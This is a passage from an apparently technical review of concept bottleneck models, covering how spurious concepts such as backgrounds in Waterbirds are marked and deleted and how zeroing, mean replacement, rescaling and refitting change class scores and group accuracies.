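For prototypes, Nauta and colleagues measured purity, meaning how often a prototype's top ten patches contain the same labelled body part. On CUB test images, PIP-Net averaged 93 percent with ConvNeXt as the underlying network and 65 percent with ResNet-50, compared with 46 percent for the earlier ProtoPNet. But purity is an awkward measure for finding shortcuts, because a coherent background prototype, such as one whose ten patches all show tree leaves, contains no body part and so counts as impure. Nauta and colleagues list leaves among the exceptions, along with prototypes for a colour. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, is less positive and reports that users often meet prototypes with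 no clear concept.

Patches are also limited because they show only where a unit responded. In a deep network, the value of one cell can depend on pixels well outside it, so a prototype whose examples all show a wing may still be sensitive to the water around the bird.

### Marking concepts as intended or spurious

Someone then has to decide which units to delete. Rao and colleagues sorted the ten concepts of their Waterbirds-100 model themselves, using the concepts' names, and already knew that the background was the shortcut.

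Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to each mark the spurious concepts in four models, a PIP-Net and a post-hoc CBM for both Waterbirds and the cats and dogs of MetaShift. The instructions gave a wolf classifier that relies on snow as an example of a shortcut. For PIP-Net, the students saw each prototype's ten top patches and could open three full images with the patch marked. For the post-hoc CBM, they saw the names of the concepts the model used. Enouen and Galhotra trained each model from three random starting points, and two students marked each version. On Waterbirds, their average agreement was 97.9 percent for image patches and 51.4 percent for text concepts. On MetaShift, it was 82.4 percent for image patches and 44.8 percent for text concepts.

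Pictures may well be easier to judge than words, but the students' criteria also differed. For patches, they had to mark concepts that "do not focus on the correct object", which they could often do by looking, whereas for text they had to mark whatever seemed "irrelevant or non-causal", which requires an opinion about causes.

The lists also differed in length, with roughly 100 to 200 prototypes against 10 to 30 text concepts, and this may matter more than it seems. Enouen and Galhotra don't define agreement. If it is the share of concepts on which both students gave the same answer, some of it will arise by chance. Two people who independently mark shares $p$ and $q$ of a list at random agree on an expected share of

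$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two students marking at random would agree on 94 percent of the prototypes if each marked 3 percent of them. If each marked half of the text concepts, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, so the observed 51.4 percent would be hardly better than guessing. If agreement instead means the number of concepts that both marked divided by the number that either marked, random halves would score only about a third, and 51.4 percent would be a moderate success. A statistic that subtracts chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would have made the two kinds of model easier to compare. The students removed similar numbers of text concepts but often disagreed about which ones.

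Enouen and Galhotra also automated the marking of text concepts with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model from OpenAI. They prompted the model with the task, such as "distinguish between WATERBIRDS and LANDBIRDS", and requested a verdict on each concept with a brief reason. The prompt defines a concept as spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias without being causally related to what the object is. They set the model's temperature to zero to make its answers repeatable. On average, the model marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. The definition may be part of the reason, since a strict reading could exclude any texture or colour that does not name a part of the animal. A newer model might classify the concepts differently, but it would still have to interpret the same definition.

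Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, for a narrower judgement. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a single class and chose which to delete for that class. They picked 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per task. They learned nothing about accuracy until they had finished, so they could not tune their choices to the test results.

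In all these procedures, people judge only concepts that the model already uses. They therefore don't mark a background concept with zero weight, but refitting the final layer can give it a nonzero weight.

### Concepts that are hard to sort

Enouen and Galhotra's general list includes "porous", "scaly", "flecked" and "bumpy". Any of these could describe plumage, sand or bark, and the word alone is not enough to tell which one CLIP responds to. Waterbirds images are composites, so one could test "porous" by putting the same bird on several backgrounds and several birds on the same background, then checking whether the score changes with the bird, the background or both. If it changes with both, the unit mixes bird and background information, and neither keeping nor deleting it is quite right.

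Rao and colleagues classed "landing" as a non-bird concept. That is right if the word means a jetty, but it could also mean the posture of a bird coming down on water, which describes the bird, though perhaps not its species. The pictures that activate the unit would be better evidence than the word. "Mouse", one of the five strongest concepts for cats in Enouen and Galhotra's MetaShift model, is similarly ambiguous. A computer mouse suggests an indoor scene, which is the shortcut. But CLIP may also give a high "mouse" score to anything small and furry, and then a user who deletes the concept because a mouse isn't part of a cat removes some real evidence about the animal.

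Some concepts with safe-looking names may still be shortcuts. The CUB attribute "tree-clinging-like body" describes a bird's shape, so a careful user would keep it. But CLIP learned from captions in which "tree" usually goes with a tree in the picture, so it may give the phrase a high score for forests as well as woodpeckers.

On CelebA, whether a concept is marked as a shortcut depends on what the definition counts as the object. The original model used "male face" as evidence for dark hair and "female face" as evidence for blond hair. A face is an anatomical attribute of the person, but the task is to classify hair. Eyebrows are harder to judge. They are not the hair being classified, but eyebrow colour and hair colour share some biological causes, so the correlation may also hold in new photographs.

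A concept can also be a shortcut for one class and essential to another. In one test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, every training picture of a table also contains a dog, but the test pictures of tables do not. "Dog" is then a shortcut for the class "table", but it would be the most useful concept for a class of dogs. The researchers therefore set only the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero. Enouen and Galhotra ask for one verdict per concept for the whole task. This is quicker, but they acknowledge that a concept then cannot be marked as a shortcut for only some classes.

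### What follows if people dispute the sorting

The comparison between keeping only the intended concepts and removing only those depends on who decides which concepts are intended. Two doubtful concepts can be sorted in four ways, which gives four versions of each edited model. Testing every version takes little computation, because removal involves no training and the concept scores for the test images stay the same. Even ten disputed concepts give only 1,024 versions. The dispute does not affect the conclusion if worst-group accuracy rises under every reasonable sorting. If it rises under some and falls under others, the result is best reported as a range. In Enouen and Galhotra's sessions, worst-group accuracy after removing text concepts on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 15.8 points, though this includes differences between training runs as well as between students.

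Choosing the sorting with the highest worst-group accuracy would not settle the dispute, because that score can't show whether "landing" means a jetty or a bird's posture. It would also involve tuning on group labels, and it would favour deleting a real bird feature if the deletion happened to help the worst group.

Some disputes over whether a concept is a shortcut are about where people will use the model. Habitat is good evidence for a bird's species in the wild, so an ornithologist who photographs birds where they live might want to keep "lake". Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may keep a "spurious" concept that they know will perform well in practice. On Waterbirds, the test backgrounds are balanced, so the user doesn't have this reason to keep "lake".

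## What deleting a concept does to the class scores

The usual way to delete concepts is to set their final-layer weights to zero. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) notes that this is equivalent to cutting the units out of the network. The deleted concepts then stop influencing the class, but deleting them can also push every image towards the same class, including images in which the concepts are absent. This side effect can be larger than the intended effect.

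### A constant shift and a part that varies

For two classes, one can write a linear final layer as a single score:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant, the bias. A positive $s$ means "waterbird". Setting $w_j$ to zero changes $s$ by $-w_j z_j$. If $\bar{z}_j$ is the mean of $z_j$ over some set of images, simple algebra splits this change into two parts:

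$$-w_j z_j = -w_j \bar{z}_j - w_j (z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

The second part varies between images. If concept $j$ is a background, this part removes the shortcut by cancelling the score advantage that a bird on water had over the same bird on land. The first part is the same for every image, so it removes no information about them. Like a change in $b$, it moves the threshold between the two classes.

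Training fits $b$ with all the concepts present. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), for example, penalises large weights, which leaves each class with 25 to 35 non-zero weights, but does not penalise a large $b$. The bias can therefore cancel the concepts' average contribution. After a concept is deleted, $b$ still cancels that concept's average contribution.

With more than two classes, each class has its own bias and weights, and the prediction depends only on differences between class scores. Deleting concept $j$ everywhere shifts the score of class $c$ relative to that of class $c'$ by $-(w_{cj} - w_{c'j})\,\bar{z}_j$. Deleting a concept with a large positive weight for one class and zero weight for the others therefore lowers that class's relative score on every image.

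### A worked example with four groups

Suppose a CBM has two concepts, "waterbird body" and "lake", both scored with CLIP. The numbers are invented, though their size is realistic. The body score is 0.26 for waterbirds and 0.20 for landbirds, with a weight of 20. The lake score is 0.27 on water and 0.19 on land, with a weight of 40, and $b$ is −13.8. A waterbird on land then has the score

$$20 \times 0.26 + 40 \times 0.19 - 13.8 = -1.0$$

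and the answer is "landbird", which is wrong. The table gives the scores of all four groups, first with the original lake score, then with "lake" set to zero, and then with the lake score replaced by its mean, 0.23.

| Group | Original | Lake set to zero | Lake set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.2 | −8.6 | 0.6 |
| Waterbird on land | −1.0 | −8.6 | 0.6 |
| Landbird on water | 1.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 |
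| Landbird on land | −2.2 | −9.8 | −0.6 |

The original classifier gets both mismatched groups wrong because the background changes the score by 3.2 and the bird changes it by only 1.2. Setting "lake" to zero removes the background's influence, so a waterbird has the same score on water and on land. But it also lowers the scores by 9.2 on average, so the classifier labels every image a landbird. Replacing the lake score with its mean removes only its variation, and the classifier gets all four groups right.

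Worst-group accuracy is zero both before and after "lake" is set to zero, but the background gap falls from 100 points to zero in both classes. AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks images, rises from 0.75 to 1 if half of each class is on each background. Replacing "lake" with its mean would give the same AUROC, because the two edited models differ only in their threshold. Comparing AUROC before and after a deletion is therefore an easy way to distinguish a lost feature from a moved threshold.

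The opposite edit, setting "waterbird body" to zero, gives scores of −3.0 on water and −6.2 on land, so the model again classifies every image as a landbird. This matters when comparing keeping bird concepts with removing them, because the two edited models give identical answers even though one has only bird information left and the other has only background information. Setting the body score to its mean, also 0.23, instead gives scores of 1.6 on water and −1.6 on land, and the model classifies purely by background, as expected.

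The result also depends on which images are used to compute the mean. Any constant between 0.215 and 0.245 would work for "lake" in this example. If half of the images are on water, the mean is 0.23. But in the standard Waterbirds training set, only about 26 percent are on water, which gives a mean of 0.211. A waterbird would then score −0.17, and every image would again be classified as a landbird. (Fitting the model to those images would also change $b$, so the exact figures would differ.) One remedy is to average the lake score within each class and take the midpoint of the two averages. Because 5 percent of the landbirds and 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water, the midpoint is 0.23. This requires class labels but no background labels.

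### Why the harm depends on the concept layer

The constant shift is large when a concept's mean score is far from zero relative to how much the score varies, as it is for CLIP similarities. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, report that these similarities typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean was 0.15 and nine-tenths of the scores were between 0.11 and 0.19. The reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.014 to 0.032 for individual concepts. A typical mean is therefore roughly five to ten standard deviations above zero, and the constant part of a deletion is larger than the varying part by the same factor. In the example above, the factor is just under six.

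Pictures without a lake have a lake score of 0.19, so a score of zero doesn't represent a picture without a lake. The gap between zero and 0.19 is more than twice the gap between pictures without a lake and pictures with one, so a zero acts as extremely strong evidence for land in the final layer.

The result also depends on how the concept scores are scaled. Bénard and colleagues rescale each concept so that its training scores run from 0 to 1, as do Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) in *CHOQOLATE*. If the lake scores originally run from 0.19 to 0.27, this rescaling gives the classifier a lake weight of 3.2 and a bias of −6.2 without changing any image's class score. Setting the lake weight to zero now treats every picture as a land picture, so waterbirds score −1.0 instead of −8.6 and are still narrowly misclassified. Subtracting the mean from the lake score instead also leaves the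 predictions unchanged and makes the bias −4.6, but setting the weight to zero then has the same effect as replacing every lake score with the mean.

Zeroing works better for units from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a unit is active on a share $q$ of images, with an average value of $h$ when active. Its mean is $qh$, so the constant shift is $-wqh$. For a unit that is active on 1 percent of images, this is a hundredth of what the unit contributes when active, and the other 99 percent of images keep exactly the same scores. The final layer also often received zero from such a unit during training. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) suggests replacing a unit's value with its most common one, which is zero for a sparse unit but would be somewhere near the middle of the range for a CLIP similarity.

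This advantage may shrink on Waterbirds. Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder to be sparse on web images, but half of the Waterbirds test images have a water background, and a "beach" unit could be active on many of them. If one such unit adds 3.2 on water and nothing on land, deleting it scores every image as if it had a land background, as with the rescaled lake score. Deletion is safer when the model has concepts for both backgrounds, as Rao and colleagues' classifier did, with "beach" among its waterbird concepts and "forest" among its landbird concepts. If "beach" adds 1.6 on water and "forest" subtracts 1.6 on land, the two constant shifts cancel when both concepts are deleted, provided that the backgrounds are equally common. Deleting only "beach" would leave a bias towards landbirds.

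### Zero, the mean and other replacement values

Much of the research on replacement values concerns language models, where researchers delete parts of a network to find out which ones a task requires. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing in training makes it a neutral state. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) says that a zero can be unusual enough to act as a strong signal itself, whereas the mean is a reasonable guess at the withheld value. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing a part's output with its mean, or with its value on another input, deletes what varies across inputs and keeps what is constant, which is the same split as in the formula above.

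Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the model needed, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. They argue that a measure of importance should count only the first. Their method replaces a part's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, and they prove that no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply the right name. For the median part of the network, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the mean, so even the mean inserted a good deal of false information.

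This result can't transfer directly to a CBM. In a language model, an unusual value passes through many further layers and can disrupt them. In a linear final layer, it enters a single sum, so the only false information it can add is a constant shift in the class score. In a two-class model, replacing the concept with the best constant, the mean or zero therefore gives the same ranking of images. Choosing the constant is equivalent to choosing the classification threshold, so choosing it by accuracy on the mismatched groups is another way of tuning on group labels.

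*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a small language model by overwriting weights with either zeros or the overall mean of the weights. The two replacements had nearly the same effect on the output because the mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. This case resembles a rarely active autoencoder unit more than a CLIP score.

Zeroing can also make an irrelevant part look important. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model had to keep more of its original parts to maintain performance when the removed parts were set to zero than when they were set to their means. A CBM can have the same problem. Suppose the concept "photograph" scores 0.25 on every image and has a weight of 40. It can't help distinguish images, but deleting it lowers every score by 10.

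The choice of replacement value tends to matter more when one keeps a few parts and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the parts that a new method had identified preserved the language model's prediction in 33 percent of cases when the rest were set to zero, and in 3 percent when the rest took values from other inputs. When the same parts were deleted instead, the choice changed the result by only seven points. Zero gave the more favourable result because most of the replaced parts had been lowering the predicted word's score. In the lake example, zero does harm instead. The direction of the error depends on the signs of the deleted contributions, and for a CBM one can calculate it beforehand by summing $-w_j\bar{z}_j$ over the concepts to be deleted.

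Replacing a concept's score with its value from another image avoids the constant shift on average but adds noise. In the lake example, with half of the images on water, each image has an even chance of receiving a lake score of 0.27 or 0.19. Waterbirds are classified correctly when they receive 0.27 and landbirds when they receive 0.19, so accuracy is 50 percent in every group. The gap between backgrounds disappears because the borrowed score is unrelated to the image, but the noise is as large as the shortcut's effect was. Averaging the class score over many borrowed values gives the same result as using the mean.

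### Rescaling, projecting and refitting

Instead of filling the gap with a constant, one can give the deleted weight to the concepts that remain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this, with the explicit aim of correcting the imbalance between classes that deletion causes. If $P$ is the set of deleted positive weights of a class and $R$ the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_R\rVert_1}\right)$$

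so that the total stays the same. In ten MetaShift tests, including the one with tables and dogs, deletion alone raised average accuracy from 65.6 to 68.6 percent. Deleting and rescaling raised it to 75.0 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from restoring the balance, which is fairly direct evidence that the constant shift matters in practice. Fine-tuning on images from the test distribution reached 85.9 percent.

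In the lake example, the body weight rises from 20 to 60, and the scores become 1.8 for waterbirds and −1.8 for landbirds. Rescaling works here because both concepts have a mean of 0.23, so 60 times the mean still cancels the bias. If the remaining concepts had a lower mean than the deleted ones, a shift would remain. Rescaling also multiplies any background information hidden in the remaining concept scores.

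These edits to the final layer do not affect any path that bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid model with a second predictor that uses the image's features directly. Deleting and rescaling improved the hybrid by about 6 points, compared with 9 for the plain model, probably because the second predictor still contained some of the deleted information.

Projection acts earlier, on the image vector itself. If $\hat{c}$ is the vector for "lake", scaled to length 1, projection subtracts the image vector's component in that direction:

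$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{c})\,\hat{c}$$

The lake score is then exactly zero for every image, so with an unchanged final layer, the class scores shift by the same constant as before. The score of every concept whose vector is not at right angles to $\hat{c}$ also changes. This can help by removing lake information hidden in a concept such as "webbed feet", but it can also damage a clean concept. If the vectors for "waterbird body" and "lake" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and we ignore the rescaling of the image vector after projection, the body score drops by half of the lake score, to 0.125 for waterbirds on water and 0.105 for landbirds on land. These two groups are the easiest to confuse, and the gap between their scores shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02. The body score did not depend on the background before the projection, but water now lowers it.

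Koh and colleagues argued that even if some combination of neurons in an ordinary network predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's values so that only that concept changes. P-ClArC, one of the corrections that Delzer and Bender tested, sets the component along the unwanted direction to a constant instead of zero. This avoids the shift but still affects related concepts.

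Refitting the final layer without the deleted units replaces $b$ and all the weights, so the constant shift disappears. In the lake example, the fit would put the threshold somewhere between the two body scores. But the concept scores do not change, and if a remaining concept partly encodes the background, the new fit can give it a larger weight. Refitting also requires training data, and the refitted model differs from the original in more than the deleted units.

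| Operation | What it leaves in place | Result in the lake example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the weight to zero | The other weights, and a bias that no longer suits them | All images become landbirds |
| Replacing by a balanced mean | The other weights and the concept's average contribution | All groups correct |
| Borrowing a value from another image | The average contribution, plus noise | Half of each group correct |
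| Zeroing and rescaling | The proportions among the remaining weights, at a larger size | All groups correct |
| Projecting out "lake" | The old final layer, with related concept scores changed | All images become landbirds |
| Refitting without "lake" | The remaining concept scores | All groups correct |

### Final layers with curves or pairs of concepts

Some final layers replace each weight by a curve. The score is then

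$$s = b + \sum_j f_j(z_j)$$

and deleting concept $j$ removes the whole curve $f_j$. The change splits as before, into $-\bar{f}_j$, where $\bar{f}_j$ is the curve's average over the images, and $-(f_j(z_j) - \bar{f}_j)$. Bénard and colleagues fit such curves with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. They found that the curves were often flat at low scores, rose or fell steeply around some threshold, and were flat again at high scores.

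Suppose that the curve for "lake" is a step, worth 0 below a similarity of 0.22 and 3.2 above it, and that the bias is −6.2. The four groups then have their original scores. Deleting the curve gives all waterbirds a score of −1.0, and the model classifies every image as a landbird. Replacing the lake score with its mean, which worked in the linear model, now causes the opposite error. The mean of 0.23 is above the step, so every image receives 3.2 and is classified as a waterbird. One has to preserve the curve's average contribution, here 1.6, rather than its value at the average score.

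The method that Bénard and colleagues use first gives every curve an average of zero over the training data, so deleting one at that stage would not change the average class score. They then move each curve so that it is zero at the concept's lowest training score and adjust the bias to compensate, which makes the curves easier to read without changing the predictions. But deleting a moved curve treats every image as if it had the concept's lowest training score. Their description suggests that they deleted the moved curves. If so, this may help explain why removing concepts without refitting produced what they call "badly calibrated classifiers", which did worse on waterbirds against both backgrounds.

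Kazmierczak and colleagues go further and let concepts interact in pairs. Their model first merges the concepts into a few nodes and then computes the class scores from the nodes. With concept scores $u_j$ between 0 and 1, each node computes

$$C(u) = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j + \sum_{j<l}\left[\beta_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l) + \gamma_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\right]$$

where no weight is negative and all of a node's weights add up to one. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum if either is. To delete a concept, they set every term that contains it to zero and multiply the node's remaining weights by a common factor, so that they again add up to one. This amounts to giving the deleted terms the weighted average of the remaining ones in the same image, which keeps the node near its usual level if the concepts have similar averages.

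A concept's share in a node is its Shapley value, which counts its own weight in full and each of its pair weights by half. Deleting the concept removes more than this share, because it removes the pair weights in full. Suppose a node gives 0.5 to "lake", 0.2 to "duck-like body" and 0.3 to the minimum of the two. The Shapley value of "lake" is 0.65, but deleting it removes a total weight of 0.8. The weight on "duck-like body" then rises from 0.2 to 1.

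On Waterbirds, this kind of deletion raised worst-group accuracy from 46.5 to 68.3 percent. A model trained without the background concepts reached 60.3 percent, and a projection method reached 58.8. Kazmierczak and colleagues took the list of misleading concepts from the design of the dataset. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling. The 68.3 percent also has an uncertainty of about 10 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the other three figures. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the worst group, but the other models were tested on the same dataset. Another possible cause is the rescaling. If a node consists almost entirely of background concepts, deleting them multiplies the few small remaining weights by a large factor, and the exact values of those weights hardly mattered during training.

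## The Waterbirds-100 test: keeping only bird concepts, or removing them

Rao and colleagues compared keeping only the bird concepts with removing only the bird concepts on Waterbirds-100, and later papers repeat their test. Rao and colleagues' model avoids some of the problems caused by zeroing weights. Its units come from a sparse autoencoder, so they are often zero anyway, and its final layer has no bias term that might need adjusting when a concept is removed.

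### A classifier with ten concepts

The model uses the autoencoder described earlier, which turns an image vector from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP into 8,192 concept scores. A linear layer then computes the two class scores from these concept scores. Only the linear layer was trained on Waterbirds-100.

Rao and colleagues trained the layer for 200 epochs with an L1 penalty on its weights. They used a coefficient of 10, compared with at most 1 in their earlier experiments on larger datasets. They then kept the five largest weights of each class and set the others to zero. The model's number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class, is therefore five. Bénard and colleagues cite a recommendation to use an NEC of about five so that people can follow the explanations. They contrast this with an NEC of about 50 for the CBM of Yuksekgonul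 and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

Cutting the weights down to five itself removed concepts without refitting. Rao and colleagues report accuracy only after this step, so their "before" model had already lost an unknown number of weaker concepts, some of which may have described backgrounds.

They then read the names of the ten surviving concepts and sorted them by hand.

| Sorted as | Evidence for landbird | Evidence for waterbird |
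|---|---|---|
| About the bird | crow, parrot, sparrow | ducks, gull |
| Not about the bird | clic, forest | beach, canoeing, landing |

The non-bird names fit the scenery well. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) lists the scenes behind the birds as bamboo forest and broadleaf forest for land, and ocean and natural lake for water. Few of these pictures are likely to contain a canoe, but the "canoeing" unit probably responds to calm water with trees around it. In a separate scene classifier, Rao and colleagues found that "canoeing" was the strongest concept for a photograph of a lagoon with no canoe in it, and the model classified the photograph as "natural lake".

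"Clic" comes from the list of frequent words that supplied the concept names, but it doesn't describe anything visible in a photograph, so counting it as a non-bird concept is a guess.

### Accuracy before and after each edit

Each edit deletes five concepts from the same ten-concept model. The table gives the percentage accuracies that Rao and colleagues report.

| Version | Overall | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
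|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 93.3 |
| Only bird concepts | 89.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| No bird concepts | 60.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

Keeping only the bird concepts raises worst-group accuracy from 57.5 to 71.3 percent, while removing them lowers it to 28.5 percent. Based on the test counts given earlier, keeping only the bird concepts gains about 434 correct answers on the mismatched groups and loses about 53 on the matched ones. The 13.8-point gain for waterbirds on land is about seven times the standard error of the original accuracy. The 1.9-point loss for waterbirds on water is about 12 of 642 images and could be partly chance.

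All values in the next table are calculated from the table above, in percentage points. The last two columns show how much more often the model predicts "waterbird" for a waterbird than for a landbird on the same kind of background. On water, for example, the original model predicts "waterbird" for 93.3 percent of waterbirds and 28.7 percent of landbirds, a difference of 64.6 points.

| Version | Background gap, landbirds | Background gap, waterbirds | Effect of the bird on water | Effect of the bird on land |
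|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.3 | 35.8 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Only bird concepts | 10.2 | 20.1 | 78.0 | 68.1 |
| No bird concepts | 66.5 | 57.0 | 14.3 | 23.8 |

On average, changing the bird affected the original model's answers about twice as much as changing the background. This is somewhat surprising, since the bird and the background predicted the training labels equally well. The model used the background as a shortcut, but relied more on the bird. Without the bird concepts, changing the background had about three times as much effect as changing the bird.

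### Why the groups move as they do

A gull in a forest illustrates the effect on the mismatched groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "gull" adds 2.0 to the waterbird score and "forest" adds 2.5 to the landbird score. The original model wrongly answers "landbird". Keeping only the bird concepts leaves scores of 2.0 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, which corrects the answer. If the bird concepts are removed instead, the scores are 0 and 2.5, and the model is wrong by a wider margin. Had "gull" added 3.0, the original answer would have been right, and removing the bird concepts would have made it wrong. Many images must be like this second case, because accuracy on landbirds in front of water fell by 42.8 points when the bird concepts were removed.

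For a gull on a beach, "gull" and "beach" both add to the waterbird score, and either is enough without the other, so the matched groups lose little accuracy when every bird concept is removed. It also helps that the test scenes come from the same four categories as the training scenes. Rao and colleagues say the edit has no adverse effect on these groups, which slightly understates the loss. The error rate rose from 1.4 to 5.0 percent for landbirds on land and from 6.7 to 14.2 percent for waterbirds on water. Presumably, the background concepts were weak in some of these pictures, and the prediction had depended on a bird concept.

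Unlike the edit in the worked example with "lake", these edits did more than move the threshold between the classes. Moving the threshold would raise accuracy in both waterbird groups and lower it in both landbird groups, or the reverse. Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy in one group of each class and lowered it in the other, while removing them lowered it in all four groups. A threshold shift may still have contributed to the size of these changes. The number of deleted concepts can't explain why accuracy in the mismatched groups improved when only the bird concepts were kept and fell sharply when they were removed, since both edits deleted five concepts.

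Even with only bird concepts, the model misclassifies 28.7 percent of waterbirds on land. Only "gull" and "ducks" add to the waterbird score, so an albatross, cormorant, pelican or puffin that activates neither adds nothing to it. If none of the five remaining units is active, both class scores are zero, and the answer depends on how the program breaks ties. Landbird species that the dataset wrongly labels as waterbirds could account for roughly 7 points more of the error. All of these problems should affect waterbirds on water about equally, but the model classifies 91.4 percent of those correctly with the same concepts, so the background must still have an influence. Either "gull" and "ducks" respond partly to water, or CLIP recognises a waterbird less easily in front of trees.

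Similarly, the five concepts that remain after removing those named after birds still carry some information about the bird. With them, the model predicts "waterbird" for 85.8 percent of waterbirds on water and 71.5 percent of landbirds on water. If the concepts detected only the background, these rates would be equal, even if the model sometimes misjudged the scene. "Landing" may describe a bird's posture, "clic" could be almost anything, and "beach" may be slightly active for a gull on any background, because gulls and beaches often appear together in CLIP's training pictures.

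Deleting pixels instead of concepts gives a comparable result without relying on concept names. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes such a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images, using a different concept-based model without retraining it. One version of each image kept the regions the model had selected as foreground and filled the rest with the image's mean colour. The other version filled the foreground regions and kept the rest.

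| Pixels kept | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.5 | 77.0 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| Foreground only | 78.1 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Background only | 30.3 | 34.5 | 90.6 | 97.3 |

With only the background left, accuracy falls to about a third on the mismatched groups and stays above 90 percent on the matched groups, much as in the concept test. Keeping only the foreground lowers accuracy on each matched group by about nine points, compared with about two in Rao and colleagues' test. Part of this drop may come from the flat filling, which looks unlike any photograph. The model also produces the masks itself, so they may cut off parts of the bird or include some of the scenery, and a blanked-out bird can leave a recognisable outline.

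### The protocol of Petryk and colleagues

Rao and colleagues took the dataset and the scoring by group from Petryk and colleagues, who had used them to test a method for training networks. Petryk and colleagues built Waterbirds-100 with code from Sagawa and colleagues, which gave 3,694 landbird and 1,101 waterbird images for training. They reported worst-group accuracy and the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies.

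Their method deletes no concepts. It uses CLIP to find the part of each training image that matches a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", and penalises the network for being sensitive to the rest. For $m$ training images the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\text{CE}_i + \lambda\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1 - A_i)\right|\right]$$

where $\text{CE}_i$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for image $i$, $dy/dX_i$ measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and $A_i$ is CLIP's map, near 1 where the image matches the phrase and near 0 elsewhere. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest for a network whose output depends on pixels outside the bird.

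On Waterbirds-100, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 34.3 to 56.7 percent and its average over groups from 69.8 to 79.7. The ten-concept CBM has similar accuracies, 57.5 and 80.2 percent, before anyone deletes a bird or background concept. CLIP alone can't explain this, because an ordinary logistic regression that Petryk and colleagues fitted to CLIP's image features had a worst-group accuracy of 32.2 percent. The autoencoder, the strong L1 penalty or the cut to five weights per class may have weakened the shortcut, but the two studies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

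Petryk and colleagues also reversed the task, which is the closest precedent for deleting the bird concepts. Bird and background always agree in the training images, so the same images can teach either task. The researchers kept the images, changed the validation and test labels to "land" and "water", and replaced the phrase about birds with phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Their method classified backgrounds with an average accuracy of 89.0 percent, compared with 86.8 for an ordinary network, and a worst-group accuracy of 80.2 percent, compared with 72.9.

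The ordinary networks in the two tasks can't have been the same, though. On a mismatched image, a given answer is right for exactly one of the tasks. For any single network, the two averages over groups therefore add up to 50 plus its average accuracy on the matched groups, so their sum can't exceed 150. The reported averages add up to 156.6. One possible reason is that the researchers selected networks by validation accuracy, and the validation labels had changed along with the test labels. This selection may have pushed the networks towards one task or the other before the phrases had any effect.

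A later paper, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao et al., 2023), repeats the test in both directions with other penalties, calling them the "conventional" and "reversed" versions. The penalties mostly worked, but in the reversed version some networks still focused on the bird and misclassified the background.

*Discover-then-Name* applies this idea to a finished model instead of during training. Keeping only the bird concepts corresponds to the conventional task, and removing them corresponds to the reversed one. The scoring differs, however, because Rao and colleagues always count the bird as the right answer, so a successful switch to the background appears as a sharp drop in accuracy. If their three versions are scored by the background instead, the average accuracy over groups is 65.8 percent before the edits, 57.6 percent with only bird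 concepts and 80.9 percent without them (calculated from the first accuracy table). Removing five concepts therefore produced a fairly good background classifier, though it was weaker than Petryk and colleagues' networks.

### Missing controls

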